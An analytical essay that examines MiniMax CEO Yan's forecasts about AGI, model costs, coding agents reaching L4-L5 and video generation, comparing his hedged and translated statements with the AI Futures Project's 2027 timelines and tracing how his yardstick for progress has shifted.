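The 2024 forecast was about a product, not intelligence. Yan told Sun that an app for the masses might take "around three years", then said "at least three years" in the same answer. He had just predicted that models would become reliable enough to help with real tasks within a year, so he expected a gap of about two years between a useful model and a hugely popular app. In October 2025, 15 months after Yan's forecast, OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. Yan was too cautious if a killer app needs only a very large audience, but his forecast may still hold if the app must also become part of daily life, as WeChat has in China, where people use it to pay bills and talk to their families.

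A year later he sounded surer about AGI, although how sure depends on the translation. TMTPost's *AI Will Become More Accessible, and AGI Is Inevitable, Says MiniMax CEO* (2025) quotes him as saying "AGI will definitely be realized". In the English text that MiniMax published, he said "We believe AGI will become a reality", and his next sentence began "If AGI is achieved". Even the stronger version is a weak forecast, because it gives no date and so no delay could prove it wrong.

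In the same speech, Yan was more exact about costs. He expected the cost of running leading models to fall by another factor of ten in the next year or two. Between December 2025 and February 2026, MiniMax cut the cost of running its M2 models by more than half, according to Futunn's transcript. He also expected the cost of training a single model not to rise much, but that forecast looks less well supported. MiniMax's research and development spending rose 139% to $297 million in the first half of 2026, mainly because it bought more cloud computing for training, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). That total covers many models and experiments, so it doesn't disprove his forecast, but M4 is far larger than M2, and larger models usually cost more to train.

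### The 2027 remark

In Yan's January 2026 interview with the Global Times, Yang asked him where the key breakthrough for the next generation of models would come. Yan answered that it depended on whether AI could do the work of an AI researcher, then added that part of the industry believed disruptive developments would appear in 2027. The newspaper printed this part of the interview under a subheading that means "Disruptive developments will appear in 2027", without mentioning there that Yan had attributed the prediction to others.

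By contrast, he presented the next sentence as his own view, based on MiniMax's practice and observations, of what the company's models should aim for. He did not mention 2027 again, but he didn't reject the prediction either, and he had raised it without being asked for a year. We can infer that he took 2027 seriously as a possibility, but not that it was his forecast. He also didn't say what the disruption would be or mention AGI in that answer.

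The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario "AI 2027", went much further in November 2026. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported that every contributor thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the member with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

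Both statements are about the same subject and year, but only the group's can be scored. The group set a standard (replacing the best researchers), named a condition and took responsibility for the forecast. Yan's "AI researcher" could make AI even if it were much weaker than the best human researcher. Their agreement on the year is also poor evidence that either is right, because the group had published "AI 2027" months before Yan spoke and its members may be among the people he had in mind.

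The contrast is sharper for AGI itself. The group gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. On the podcast that month, Yan said Chinese and American models were both still at an early stage in progress toward AGI.

These views are compatible if "early" refers to how much progress remains rather than how long it will take. Something that doubles every six months is only a sixteenth of the way to its goal two years before reaching it. But Yan gave no rate of progress from which to calculate a date. His criterion for AGI may also push the date back, because an AI might be able to develop new theories years before science depends on it. Laboratories would still have to test the theories, and scientists would have to adopt them.

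### What he told investors to expect in 2026

Yan's boldest dated forecast was that programming would reach L4 to L5, the levels of a colleague and an organization, during 2026. In his prepared remarks on the March call, he said that this intelligence "will emerge", but he was more guarded when he answered a question later. He was still firm that AI would move towards working like a colleague, but said only that it would "possibly" make innovative discoveries and coordinate complex organizations. A second English version of the call, Dolphin Research's *MiniMax (Trans)* (2026), has the same "possibly" in the same place. Yan then called "this" highly probable, which applies most clearly to AI working like a colleague and less clearly to the discoveries and coordination.

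Press reports blurred the distinction. KrASIA's *MiniMax's ARR tops USD 150 million as it pivots toward an AI* (2026) reported that L4 or L5 intelligence "could begin to emerge", which is softer than Yan's opening remarks. Yicai Global (2026) described coding AI as becoming a colleague and "even reaching" L4 to L5, which suggests that a colleague ranks below L4, although Yan used the term for L4 itself.

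The starting point of Yan's forecast is also disputed. Yan treated L3 as the level of ordinary agents at the time, but Xue (2026) put coding just short of L3 at the Shanghai Forum. That talk was probably in April, since it refers to Nvidia's March conference as "last month". By Xue's dates, the industry took more than two years to go from L1, with ChatGPT, to L2 in 2025. For Yan's forecast to hold, coding would then have had to complete L3 and reach L4 in about eight months. Xue may have set a higher bar for L3, which included delivering finished work as a person would.

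By December, the part of Yan's forecast about a colleague had some support. M3 had completed tasks close to his examples of L4, although it was not dependable across other work. The AI Futures Project's estimate of faster research at one laboratory also supports that part. Yan's forecast covered programming as a whole, so MiniMax's models could help confirm it, but their failures couldn't refute it. In August MiniMax was more cautious. It expected models to increasingly take "sustained responsibility for complex, multi-step tasks", and did not mention L4, L5 or a year.

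Yan's forecast for office work is harder to assess. He expected agents to get better at delivering finished work and a larger share of workplaces to use them, with progress in 2026 comparable to that in programming in 2025. But he gave no figures for either measure in programming, so there is no baseline for comparison. Xue allowed one to two years for office skills to speed up as coding had, rather than 2026 alone. In its August outlook, MiniMax still placed the change in the future.

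Yan's video forecast partly came true. He said on the podcast that the American company fal.ai had adapted MiniMax's H3 to make five seconds of video in three seconds. Developers had used such models for round-the-clock broadcasts that respond to what the audience wants to see. But H3's own clips fall well short of the finished medium and long videos he had described.

On the March call with investors, Yan said the three developments together could multiply the volume of tokens (the small units of text or other data that models process) by ten to a hundred. MiniMax charges customers for using its models, so whatever Yan believed, his forecast of technical progress also served a commercial purpose by describing a larger market for its product. The company's investor relations director had warned listeners that actual results might differ.

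Two months later, a reporter asked Yan when MiniMax would make a profit. According to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026), he replied that the industry's main concern was still faster development and that Chinese AI would make "a major leap forward this year". He gave no date for profits, and his forecast was too vague to check.

His July memo about his salary gives no date for AGI either. The phrase Shen quotes from it, "until the day we achieve AGI", ties his pay to MiniMax achieving AGI, not to the first AGI anywhere. In the memo, sent while the company was seeking $2 billion from investors, Yan also promised long-serving staff shares worth 4% of the company and another 1% for a fund for open-source developers. The salary promise is weak evidence of how long he expects to wait, because it is open-ended and most of his wealth is in shares.

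### Where the term AGI appears

MiniMax used the term AGI more freely in mid-2025 than in its later documents. Caproasia's *China AI Startup MiniMax Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reproduces a profile of the company from that period. The profile, written in the first person plural, calls MiniMax "a leading global Artificial General Intelligence technology company" working "towards AGI". In its listing document that December, MiniMax described itself as a foundation model company. On the March 2026 call, Yan said MiniMax would become a platform company, and the August business outlook does not use the term AGI.

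The change of wording between the profile, the listing document and the half-year report is weak evidence that Yan changed his mind about the goal. Those documents have different readers and legal requirements, and he used the term in the January interview, the March call, the July memo and the November podcast.

Yan, too, uses "AGI" loosely. On the March call he described video generation as one of the largest markets in "the AGI field", after coding and assistants. In January he said that in the AGI era the real product is the model itself. In both remarks he seems to mean today's industry, while in the memo he means something nobody has built yet. Taken literally, "the AGI era" would imply that he thinks AGI has arrived.

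### A change of view or a change of yardstick?

Between the company's first years and 2026, the signs of progress that Yan and his company stressed changed considerably.

| Period | Sign of progress | Who said so, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Passing for a person in text, pictures and sound | Xue, looking back in 2026 |
| 2024 | Fewer errors | Yan, at the time |
| 2025 | AI doing more of the company's work and helping to build better models | Yan, at the time |
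| 2026 | AI that does research, then AI that science relies on | Yan, at the time |

The first row is the weakest because it rests on a colleague's memory. MiniMax's products from that period offer some support. In its first year, the company trained early language, image and audio models and tested them in Glow, a virtual-companion chat app that soon had millions of users. Yan's nickname in the company was IO, which Xue explained as "input and output". That fits Yan's later insistence on several kinds of input and output, but IO is also one of the most common abbreviations in computing.

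Some of Yan's own statements suggest that his view has changed. In July 2024 he told Sun that "the primary goal is to improve our text models", which is a surprising priority if AGI meant human-like communication through every channel. A year later he illustrated progress mainly with work that AI could do, and by 2026 with research. A model can get better at programming without getting better at passing for a person on the phone. Yan has also said that ChatGPT changed his timetable, so he revised at least one important belief early on.

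The other reading is that he kept the same goal and changed how he measured progress as earlier problems eased. Reliability matters most when a model gets half its answers wrong. Once people can trust it with routine work, it is more useful to measure how much work it takes over, and later whether it can do research.

Several remarks fit this reading. In August 2024 Yan listed both reducing errors and multimodality as technical challenges, so one had not replaced the other. His 2025 speech covered AI-made videos as well as code. In March 2026 he still said that AGI must involve multimodal input and output. (Dolphin Research's version of this remark has "multimodal" where Futunn's has "dynamic".) On the November podcast he again called multimodality a necessary path because it supplies richer data, though he conceded that MiniMax might have advanced faster at first with a single modality.

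The story of his grandfather's memoir combines the two ideas. His grandfather couldn't type and had trouble putting his memories in order, so an AI that helped him would have needed to understand speech and work as an editor. But Yan told the story years later, so it can't establish what he thought when he founded the company.

The evidence from 2024 onwards suggests that Yan has kept the same goal but changed how he measures progress towards it, since he keeps returning to his older concerns alongside the new ones. It can't show whether he thought differently in 2023. A dated interview from that year in which he defined AGI or estimated its arrival would be better evidence than any of the later recollections.

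Even so, the role of multimodality may have shifted during 2026. In March he considered it a requirement for AGI. In November he presented it as a way to keep improving models, while his test for AGI was whether science relied on AI for its breakthroughs. 字母AI paraphrased that test, so its exact wording is not reliable. But the two standards can conflict, because a text-only AI researcher could pass the November test but fail the March requirement.
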